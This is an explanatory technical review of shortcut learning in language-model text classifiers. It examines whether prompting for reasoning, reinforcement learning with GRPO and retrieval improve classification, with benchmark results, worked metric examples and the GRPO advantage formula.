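# Reasoning training and retrieval as remedies for shallow pattern matching in language-model classifiers

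## What is shallow pattern matching, and which remedies are proposed?

Text classification is the task of giving a document one or more labels from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Many classifiers are now language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can classify by shallow pattern matching, which means choosing a label from surface cues that correlate with it in the training data but do not determine it. For example, a model may rely on words that often accompany a label. This can produce the right label, but the model follows those words even in a document where another detail determines the correct label.

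*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient will be readmitted. One patient had spots on the liver that looked like cancer. The doctors took a biopsy and sent the patient home in stable condition, with the result pending and an outpatient oncology visit ten days away. A language model prompted to think step by step wrongly predicted readmission, citing suspected metastatic disease, the pending biopsy and a likely need for chemotherapy soon. Cancer brings patients back to hospital when the disease is unstable or intensive treatment is under way, but this patient was stable and had not begun treatment. EXTC, a classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on reasoning guided by a written rulebook, gave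 the correct label. The rulebook contains an exception for this situation.

The model that failed did write out its reasoning, but its plausible clauses all elaborated the cue. A readmission label records what happened later, and a stable patient may still come back, so a single correct or incorrect prediction is weak evidence of how well a classifier read the notes. Judging that takes tests over many cases.

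### Two ways to build a classifier

A language model turns its input into an internal state, a long list of numbers, and uses that state to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). One way to make it a classifier is to attach a classification head, a small output layer that turns the internal state into one score per label without generating text. The other is to list the labels in the prompt and have the model write one.

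In *GenCLS++*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suspect that using a classification head lowers accuracy because the head starts from random values while the rest of the model has already had long training. Adding a label also means resizing the head and training it again. With generated labels, a developer can add a category by editing the prompt, and any improvement in the underlying model carries over. On three of four public datasets, however, plain fine-tuning with generated labels scored 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points below other groups' published results for heads. On the fourth, it scored 1.4 points higher.

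Developers usually adapt either kind of classifier by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that contain the desired output. For a generated label, training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label's tokens, given the prompt and the document. This loss does not depend on why the label is correct. If "biopsy pending" goes with readmission in most of the training summaries, a rule that looks only for the phrase lowers the loss on all of those summaries, and the few exceptions only weakly counteract it.

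### Tests for shallow pattern matching

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their toy example shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location instead of shape. Test sets are usually random samples of the same data, so they contain the same coincidence, and a high score doesn't show whether the network learned shape or location.

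A change that breaks the coincidence can separate them, and three such changes are useful. Changing a decisive detail should change the label, changing an irrelevant detail should not, and the classifier should still work on data from a new source. In the biopsy case, adding a sentence saying that chemotherapy had started should push the prediction towards readmission, changing the home town should not affect it, and the classifier should work about as well on another hospital's summaries.

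*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models attend to decisive details. Experts made small edits to test examples that changed the true label. In one pair, a claim that schools should require uniforms becomes a claim that schools should ban them, so an argument against the claim turns into an argument for it. The edits keep nearly all the wording, so a rule based on surface cues has little to distinguish the two versions. Across ten datasets, models scored lower on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%. The researchers also proposed a stricter measure, consistency, which credits a model only if it labels every example in a cluster of edits correctly. They note that a failure shows the model's rule is wrong near that example, but a pass cannot show that the rule is right, since nobody can write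 out every possible edit.

Conversely, irrelevant details can change a model's answer. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) took 16 diseases for which a patient's gender has no diagnostic value. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, about each discharge summary twice, changing one gender word in the prompt but not the clinical note. The evidence was identical, so whenever the two answers differed, one had to be wrong. They differed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension and was 35.1% for diabetes. These rates may not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026, but they matter for anyone who runs a small model on clinical notes.

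Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had earlier turned both ideas into a general checklist, with "invariance" tests for irrelevant changes and "directional" tests for changes that should move the output. Swapping one place name for another changed the rating from Google's commercial sentiment service on 20.8% of airline tweets. Adding a plainly negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the service rate the tweet noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time. They also tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on spotting duplicate questions. It was 91.1% accurate on the standard data but failed on 98% of pairs in which one question asks about doing something before a given time and the other about doing it after.

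Testing a classifier on data from new sources is the hardest test to arrange, and often the most revealing. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not met in training. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. However, a drop in accuracy on new data is weaker evidence of shallow pattern matching than a failure on edited inputs, because another hospital may treat different patients or discharge them earlier, and then even a sound rule loses accuracy.

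### How such tests exposed earlier models

The best-known demonstration concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. That rule works when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but it fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". To test their suspicion, they used sentence templates to build HANS, a test set with 10,000 examples for each of three versions of the rule. Each version gives the right answer for half of its examples and the wrong answer for the other half.

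All four models tested scored well on MNLI, the standard inference benchmark that supplied their training data. On HANS, they were nearly perfect where the rule was right but mostly scored below 10% where it was wrong, when guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on sentences that only swap subject and object.

The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could fit them with a second shortcut based on the word "not". Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it had the grammatical knowledge it needed, but little in its training required using it. Adding HANS-style examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

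In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped cases like this with others from image recognition and medicine, and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. The problem persists in newer models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that large language models frequently relied on shortcuts, and that adding a few worked examples to the prompt did not fix this. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples, when the correct share is half.

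However, a cue in the data does not show that a model relies on it, so any claim that a classifier "just matches patterns" also needs a test of the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether models used such cues, they rewrote examples to remove a cue while preserving the meaning, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Of ten candidate cues, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found cues in the data but no model that used them.

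### The two remedies

The first proposed remedy is better reasoning, which the 2024 study suggested might help where examples in the prompt had not. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that a model produces before its answer. In principle, it lets the model work out the decisive facts, such as whether treatment has begun or the disease is stable, before choosing a label. The readmission case suggests that simply asking for this reasoning is not enough. When Sakib and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, the model corrected 35.7% of its errors but changed 47.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

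One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several complete answers to an input, called rollouts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores the rollouts for one input against each other. He et al. used a typical reward for classification: one point if the output follows the required format and one if the label is correct. This kind of reward is label-only because it ignores what the reasoning says. A rollout that reaches "not readmitted" through nonsense gets the same reward as one that notices that no treatment has begun. A root-cause reward also checks whether the reasoning names the true reason for the label, but someone has to supply that reason for every training case.

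Developers often combine reinforcement learning with distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model writes a reasoning trace for each training document, the developers discard traces that end in the wrong label, and the small model learns to reproduce the rest. Like a reward based only on the label, this filter can accept a trace that reaches the correct label through a bad argument.

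The second remedy, retrieval, adds material to the model's prompt and leaves its parameters unchanged. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches relevant documents from a collection and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. For a classifier, the added material might be similar labelled cases, definitions of the labels, rules, or worked reasoning. He and colleagues used similar cases, converting every training example into a vector of numbers and adding the three examples most similar to the new input. They also had a language model write a short definition of each category.

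Retrieval could help with the biopsy case by supplying the exception that the model missed. It could also make things worse, because similarity search is itself a kind of surface matching. A summary that mentions a suspicious liver lesion will tend to retrieve other summaries about cancer, and if most of those patients were readmitted, the retrieved cases reinforce the model's reliance on the cue.

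### Three meanings of "reasoning-augmented generation"

The two remedies have similar names and people combine them freely, so one phrase can mean different things. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning-augmented" for a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label and does no retrieval.

Superagent's *ReAG* (2025), a software company's blog post, uses the name for a way of choosing sources without similarity search. The model reads each document whole and judges whether it is useful and which passages matter. The company argues that ordinary retrieval treats similar-sounding text as relevant. Its method requires a separate model call for every document. Compagnoni, Morini and colleagues (2025), in *ReAG*, use the same name for a system that answers questions about images. This system combines the two approaches by running a similarity search,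 after which a second model filters out irrelevant passages and the answering model reasons over the rest.

The third meaning is retrieval of stored reasoning. Arabzadeh and colleagues collect reasoning traces that models wrote while solving earlier problems, then retrieve the relevant ones for a new problem. They call this "retrieval over thinking traces", which is a clearer name.

The sections below on prompting, reinforcement learning, long documents, code and false alarms cover reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The section on similar cases, definitions and rules covers ordinary retrieval. The section after that covers stored reasoning and models that search while they reason.

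### Measures

How good a classifier looks depends heavily on the measure. The table below gives invented counts for 1,000 discharge summaries, with only the total and the 22% share of readmitted patients matching the test set that Zhou and colleagues used.

| | Predicted: readmitted | Predicted: not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually readmitted | 99 | 121 | 220 |
| Actually not readmitted | 117 | 663 | 780 |
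| Total | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly, here (99 + 663) / 1,000, or 76.2%. A classifier that always answered "not readmitted" would be 78% accurate but useless, because it would miss every readmission.

Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier finds, here 99 of 220, or 45%. Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, 99 of 216, or 46%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. It is 0.45 for "readmitted" and 0.85 for "not readmitted". Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels, 0.65, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The classifier that never predicts readmission gets a macro-F1 of 0.44. Readmission is hard to predict, and EXTC achieved a macro-F1 of about 0.65 on the real task.

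The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier flags, which here is 117 of 780, or 15%. It matters most where negatives vastly outnumber positives, as in a safety filter that screens every request to a chatbot. A filter with a 10% false positive rate blocks 100,000 of every million harmless requests, and one with a 1% rate still blocks 10,000.

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which a case counts as positive. Raising the cutoff reduces both false alarms and recall. Chegini and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, alongside accuracy at the default cutoff of 0.5. In the example above, a 1% limit would allow only 7 false alarms among the 780 patients who were not readmitted, and recall would be the share of the 220 readmitted patients who still scored above the stricter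 cutoff.

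## Does asking a model to reason first improve classification?

The simplest way to get a model to reason first requires no task-specific training. A user adds "let's think step by step" to the prompt or turns on the thinking mode that many recent models offer, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The parameters stay the same, so comparing results with and without this step shows what the written reasoning adds. On most ordinary classification tasks, it adds about a point or nothing, and the model costs several times as much to run. The gains are larger for detecting sarcasm and for choosing from long lists of emotion labels.

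### What researchers had found by 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons between prompting for written reasoning and prompting for a direct answer. Reasoning raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects through a series of moves, by 12.3 on maths and by 6.9 on logic. On everything else combined, the average was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The researchers count a problem as symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, as arithmetic does. Most text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, therefore falls under "everything else".

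"To CoT or Not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets and also found that reasoning first helps mainly with maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Writing a plan and then answering at once gave only a small part of the benefit on many datasets. Most of it came from working through the steps in writing, and a Python interpreter or logic solver running the same plan usually did better still. Written reasoning seems to help mainly by recording intermediate results, and sentiment classification involves few of those. Some specialist labels do depend on several conditions at once, and one of the few large gains outside maths and logic was on a dataset of legal arguments.

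Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where written reasoning makes models perform worse. They started from psychology experiments in which people did worse when they deliberated or put their thoughts into words, and predicted that reasoning would also hurt models wherever the limitations behind those results applied to them. In one task, the model saw 15 letter strings generated by a hidden grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed it. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Seven of the eight models tested both ways lost accuracy, though some lost only about two points. The most quoted figure, a 36.3-point drop, compares GPT-4o with a different model, o1-preview, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

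Another of their tasks, which bears directly on shallow pattern matching, had the model learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess and all earlier feedback still in the prompt. One feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique colour that identified it. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get all ten right. With written reasoning, it needed 12.5 and tended to stall at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using only the 80% feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 passes without reasoning and 6.4 with it. Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning made the model favour the seemingly general rule over the answers already in the prompt.

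So written reasoning can strengthen a model's reliance on a cue. However, the exceptions in this task were arbitrary, and a model could learn them only by memorizing them. The exception in the biopsy case has a reason (the patient is stable and has not started treatment), which a model could state in a good argument.

The parallel with people is also imperfect. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true, but reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on contradictions built from MNLI. In the 2025 published version, Liu and colleagues report both gains and losses on the three tasks where they had expected reasoning to do no harm.

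### A benchmark for text classification

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested text classification directly, comparing seven ways of prompting a model:

- **Direct answer:** the model outputs only the label.
- **Written reasoning:** the model thinks step by step, then answers.
- **Voting:** the model reasons several times independently, and the most common label wins.
- **Tree search:** the model explores branching lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising one.
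- **Graph search:** the model can also merge and revisit branches.
- **Bag of cues:** the model produces several separate fragments of evidence, and a vote or score combines them.
- **Long reasoning:** the model gets up to 2,048 tokens to reason, where the other methods get 512 per call.

No prompt in the main experiment contained worked examples, and the researchers ran every combination five times. They give the number of models as ten in their abstract, but the model list and the results cover nine. Four are small (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and five are large (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2). The table below shows macro-F1 scores averaged over the five large models, leaving out the bag of cues.

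| Task | Direct | Written reasoning | Voting | Tree | Graph | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, 4 labels | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| Question type, 6 labels | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Film sentiment, 2 labels | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| Irony in tweets, 2 labels | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Sarcasm in tweets, 2 labels | 62.8 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 67.9 |

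Guo and colleagues put the typical gain from plain written reasoning and voting at 1% to 3% on large models. The averages for plain reasoning are a little lower, ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.3. Differences this small deserve caution because one point of accuracy on the 500-question question-type test is only five questions.

The averages also hide large gains and losses. Plain reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's sarcasm score by 6.9 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's irony score by 4.6. Tree search caused the largest drops, cutting DeepSeek-V3.2 from 81.5 to 65.4 on news topics and the small GPT-4o-mini from 82.8 to 48.0. Long reasoning looks like the best choice for tweets, although it lowered Qwen3-Max's irony score by 3.5 points.

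Costs rise much faster than scores. For GPT-5.2, averaged over the five datasets:

| Method | Tokens per run | Multiple of direct | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 81,667 | 1 | 87.3 |
| Written reasoning | 170,244 | 2.1 | 87.1 |
| Long reasoning | 298,577 | 3.7 | 89.0 |
| Voting | 1,058,046 | 13 | 87.7 |
| Tree | 1,404,805 | 17 | 88.0 |
| Graph | 1,467,153 | 18 | 88.7 |

Across all the models, many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer. For GPT-5.2, long reasoning beat voting, tree search and graph search with less than a third as many tokens, so using more tokens does not by itself improve results.

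Small models showed the largest changes in accuracy. On sarcasm detection, tree search raised Qwen3-8B from 32.0% with direct answers to 67.7%. But the task has two labels, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The model's direct answers must have strongly favored one label, and nearly anything that reduced that bias would have helped. On the same tweets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.1% when answering directly, and written reasoning lowered its accuracy to 52.2%.

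Putting worked examples in the prompt also fixed part of the problem. Four examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on irony from 44.0 to 60.7 when it answered directly, and on news topics they helped more than reasoning did. Reasoning still improved scores when the prompt included examples. With four examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.0 over the five datasets when it reasoned and 72.2 when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 averaged 89.0 with reasoning and 88.1 without it.

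Reasoning can change a correct direct answer to a wrong one. For a news item reporting that the Indian state of Kerala is setting up wireless internet kiosks, the model's direct answer was correctly "Sci/Tech", but after a tree search it chose "World", presumably because the extra text dwelt on the country and its government. Reasoning also changed the label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" from the correct "Human" to "Description". It corrected other cases, such as "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers", which the direct answer had marked as not ironic. Here the literal words mislead, and spelling out what the writer means can change the label, which is close to the kind of help needed to remedy shallow pattern matching.

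Guo and colleagues scored models only on ordinary test data, not on edited inputs that would show whether a model relies on a sound rule or a shortcut. A one-point gain could therefore come from better reading or from better use of the same shortcuts.

### Two, five and 27 sentiment labels

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, asked whether the number of labels determines when reasoning helps. They used film reviews marked positive or negative, Amazon reviews on a five-step scale, and short social media texts with 27 emotion labels. Across 504 configurations, they ran seven models with thinking switched on and off, and compared five models trained to reason with the ordinary models they were based on. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because it keeps the model the same.

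The paper's headline is that reasoning lowers F1 by up to 19.9 points on film reviews and raises it by up to 16.0 on emotions. The 19.9 is the gap between two different models, DeepSeek-R1 (78.0) and DeepSeek-V3 (97.9), without examples in the prompt. With examples, both reached 99.3. In the other four pairs on film reviews, reasoning lowered the score by 0.9 to 5.3 points without examples. The 16.0 comes from turning reasoning on in a single model. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, rose from 22.0 to 38.0 on emotions.

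The table below separates the two kinds of comparison. The switch columns average 14 comparisons per dataset, since each of the seven models was tested both with no examples and with the number of examples that worked best for it.

| Dataset | Thinking ahead | Mean change from switch, no examples | Mean change from switch, best examples | Mean gap, reasoning-trained vs base, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
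| Film reviews, 2 labels | 9 of 14 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −5.9 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 labels | 6 of 14 | +0.5 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Emotions, 27 labels | 12 of 14 | +4.3 | +3.4 | −2.0 |

The gain on emotions is solid. The harm on clearly positive or negative reviews comes mostly from the reasoning-trained models, and switching thinking on changed those scores very little. The results from switching thinking on also don't show the steady trend from two labels to 27 that Huang and Wang describe, since thinking did worst on the five-step scale. The datasets differ in subject and length as well as in number of labels.

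Huang and Wang also read model outputs to see how reasoning goes wrong on simple reviews. Thinking models often hedged on clearly positive reviews by looking for something negative, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally this flipped the verdict. Suppose a clearly positive review praises the acting for three paragraphs and mentions that one subplot drags. A model that reasons first may write one line about each before choosing a label, so the complaint takes up as much room in its notes as the praise. Distinguishing disappointment from sadness requires this kind of weighing, which would explain why the same habit helps with emotions. Huang and Wang do not count how often the verdict flips, but the small switch effects on film reviews suggest that flips are rare or that other corrections offset them.

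They estimated from the time per text that thinking took 2.1 to 54 times more computation. The highest figure was for Magistral on emotions, the task where thinking helped most. They conclude that only the complex emotion task justifies the extra computation.

### A theory of why splitting a decision helps

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why the number of labels matters. It treats any question with a fixed set of possible answers as a classification problem and examines how the error grows with the number of classes, m, for a classifier that has learned the right label for each of its D training examples.

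1. Its error on a new input depends on how far away the nearest training example with the same label is, and on how quickly its predicted probabilities change with distance.
2. With more classes, each class has fewer examples (D/m), so the nearest one is farther away. The distance grows as (D/m)^(−1/d), where d is the number of independent dimensions along which the inputs really vary.
3. More classes also crowd the same space, so the probabilities have to change faster at the borders, by a factor of at least m^(1/d).

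Multiplying the two effects gives an error that scales as m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d) for a choice among m options. Written reasoning replaces one choice among N answers with a series of smaller choices. Their numbers of options multiply to N, but their errors add. Splitting therefore reduces the error when the sum of the m^(2/d) terms is smaller than N^(2/d). The error is lowest with (2/d) × ln N equal steps of e^(d/2) options each, and reasoning beyond that length raises it again.

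Suppose a coding scheme has 4,096 labels and d is 3, as in one of their illustrations. Leaving out the factors common to both methods, choosing a label in one step gives an error term of 4,096^(2/3), or 256. Six steps with four options each also cover 4,096 labels, and their error terms add up to 6 × 4^(2/3), or about 15. The predicted error is about 17 times smaller. These are relative values of an upper bound, so they indicate which method should do better and roughly by how much, but they aren't error rates.

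At d = 3, splitting a decision into two equal steps gives a smaller total than the direct term only when there are more than eight labels. A choice between two labels can't be divided into smaller choices, and spreading it over two steps raises the term from 2^(2/3), or 1.6, to 2.5. With four labels, the direct term is 2.5, and two yes-or-no steps add up to 3.2. With 27 emotions, the direct term is 9, and three steps of three options each add up to 6.2.

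These predictions match much of the evidence above, including the gains on 27 emotions and the flat results on film sentiment. They do not match the results on sarcasm, where there are only two labels but large models gained the most from long reasoning. Perhaps reasoning helps there in a way the theory leaves out, by bringing in facts such as what the tweet would mean if taken literally. Part of the gain may also come from the models doing poorly when they answered directly.

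The match with emotions also depends heavily on the assumed value of d, which nobody has measured for these tasks. Nadgir and colleagues got a d of about 6.5 when they fitted their law to an image classifier. At that value the 27-label case reverses, with about 2.8 for a direct answer and 4.2 for three steps.

Their experiments support the theory in the settings they tested. The image classifier's error rose with the number of classes, as predicted, when each class contained related images, but stayed roughly constant when classes were random mixtures. Small networks trained on artificial logic puzzles did best when every step offered the same number of options. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors when its reasoning was of medium length. None of the experiments classified text. The theory also assumes that the model already knows which next steps are plausible, and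 knowing this may be the hard part of classifying contracts or clinical notes.

### What newer models have changed

The biggest change is that accuracy is more stable across methods. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's average accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 90.4% across all seven methods, whereas tree search cut the average accuracy of the small Gemma 3 4B from 63.1% to 43.3%. Long reasoning added about five points of average accuracy over direct answers for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Qwen3-8B, the only small model tested with long reasoning, gained about 14 points, but it started from a direct score of 66.4%, and voting did almost as well. The newest model in the benchmark dates from December 2025, and there is less evidence from after that date.

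Later evidence still does not support using thinking by default. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) evaluates models as a two-label filter for messages designed to make a chatbot break its rules. Every model tested, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, had a lower F1 score with thinking on. The test allowed only modest amounts of thinking (1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and the low setting for GPT) and used a single cutoff of 0.5. At stricter cutoffs, the effect of reasoning on a model's confidence also matters, as the section on false alarms explains.

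*SyntaxBench* (2026) has more recent results, from October, on tasks involving the individual characters of a text, such as checking whether a word contains a certain letter. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. For Gemma 4 31B, thinking made little difference. DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks, scored above 99% on two of the tasks with four examples. The results show that a model released in 2026 can still lose accuracy by thinking, though these aren't document classification tasks.

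Newer models have also made this comparison harder to trust, because turning thinking off may not stop them from reasoning before they answer. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests whether the off switch removes visible text before the answer in six models, including three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and systems from OpenAI and Google. If a model still reasons with thinking off, its "direct" score already reflects some reasoning, and the measured difference will be too small, whether reasoning helps or hurts.

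## How does reinforcement learning train a classifier to reason?

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. It trains the model on its own answers, so the developer needs only inputs, correct labels and a rule for scoring an answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a language model on maths problems. "Policy" means the model being trained.

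### One training step

Take the biopsy patient again, whose correct label is "not readmitted". One GRPO step on this case has four parts.

1. The model writes a group of G complete answers to the same prompt. It picks each word with some randomness, so the answers can differ. Zhou and colleagues use G = 8, while *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Each answer earns a reward, which in Zhou and colleagues' version is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.
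3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage of answer i, where r_i is its reward and r is the list of all G rewards, is

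A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In practice, a tiny constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. The adjustment in the fourth part tries to maximise this objective:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t ( min( ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × KL ) ]

- **θ** is the model's parameters, and **E** is an average over training inputs and sampled groups.
- **o_i** is answer i, **|o_i|** is its length in tokens, and **t** runs over those tokens. Dividing by the length gives a long answer the same total weight as a short one.
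- **ρ_it** is a ratio of two probabilities for token t of answer i. The top one comes from the current parameters, and the bottom one from the parameters that wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as training changes the model.
- **clip** holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and **min** takes the smaller of the two products. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no more credit once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much.
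- **KL** (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen reference copy, and **β** sets the price of drifting. Zhou and colleagues use β = 0.001.

Right after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. If we also ignore the small KL term, the update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, except that it weights each answer by A_i instead of 1. A wrong answer has a negative weight, so the update makes the model less likely to give that answer again.

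All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If an answer misreads the biopsy result, correctly notes that the patient is stable, and ends on the right label, training reinforces both sentences equally. Over many groups, training still discourages the misreading if it leads to wrong labels more often than right ones. If it doesn't, a reward based only on the label can't remove it. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each reasoning step, scored by a second model, and this worked better than a single reward at the end.

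### An example with eight rollouts

Suppose six of the eight rollouts for the biopsy patient correctly answer "not readmitted" and two answer "readmitted". The rewards are six +1s and two −1s, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866. Each right answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.5) / 0.866, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.5) / 0.866, or about −1.73. The eight values sum to zero, since 6 × 0.58 and 2 × 1.73 both come to about 3.46.

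With rewards of this kind, the advantages depend only on the counts. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the closed form: a right answer gets the square root of (number wrong / number right), and a wrong answer gets minus the square root of (number right / number wrong). For a group of eight:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
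|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the label from that input.

Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same table, because the formula cancels any constant shift or scaling of the rewards. It also cancels any reward that the whole group earns. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) gave up to 1.5 points for putting the reasoning and the answer in marked sections in the right order, and 1 point for the right class. The format can earn more points than the label at first, but once all eight rollouts follow it, only the label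 can make their advantages differ.

### Why rollouts agree so often in classification

Uniform groups, in which all the rewards are equal, waste computation in any field. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that they take up a substantial part of GRPO's training time. Classification makes them more likely because, with only two labels, eight quite different arguments can all reach the same label and earn the same reward. Eight attempts at a long calculation can easily end in several different answers, since one slip changes the final number.

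Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by a larger teacher model. They then sampled eight answers for every training input in three tasks: checking whether a contract supports a statement, predicting from reviewers' comments whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, and predicting readmission.

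| Task | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, 3 labels | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| Paper reviews, 2 labels | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| Readmission, 2 labels | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

On paper reviews, the model would have learned nothing from about 78% of inputs. Based on the counts, roughly 80% of the individual answers were right. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, about 83% of the groups would have contained both right and wrong answers, but only 22% did. So the model's answers did not vary at random, and on most inputs it gave the same answer each time.

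Some of that agreement comes from the earlier fine-tuning, which showed the model correct reasoning for many of the same inputs. The problem also occurs in maths. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for maths models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of groups in which every answer is right keeps growing during training. The problem probably differs between the two fields only in degree.

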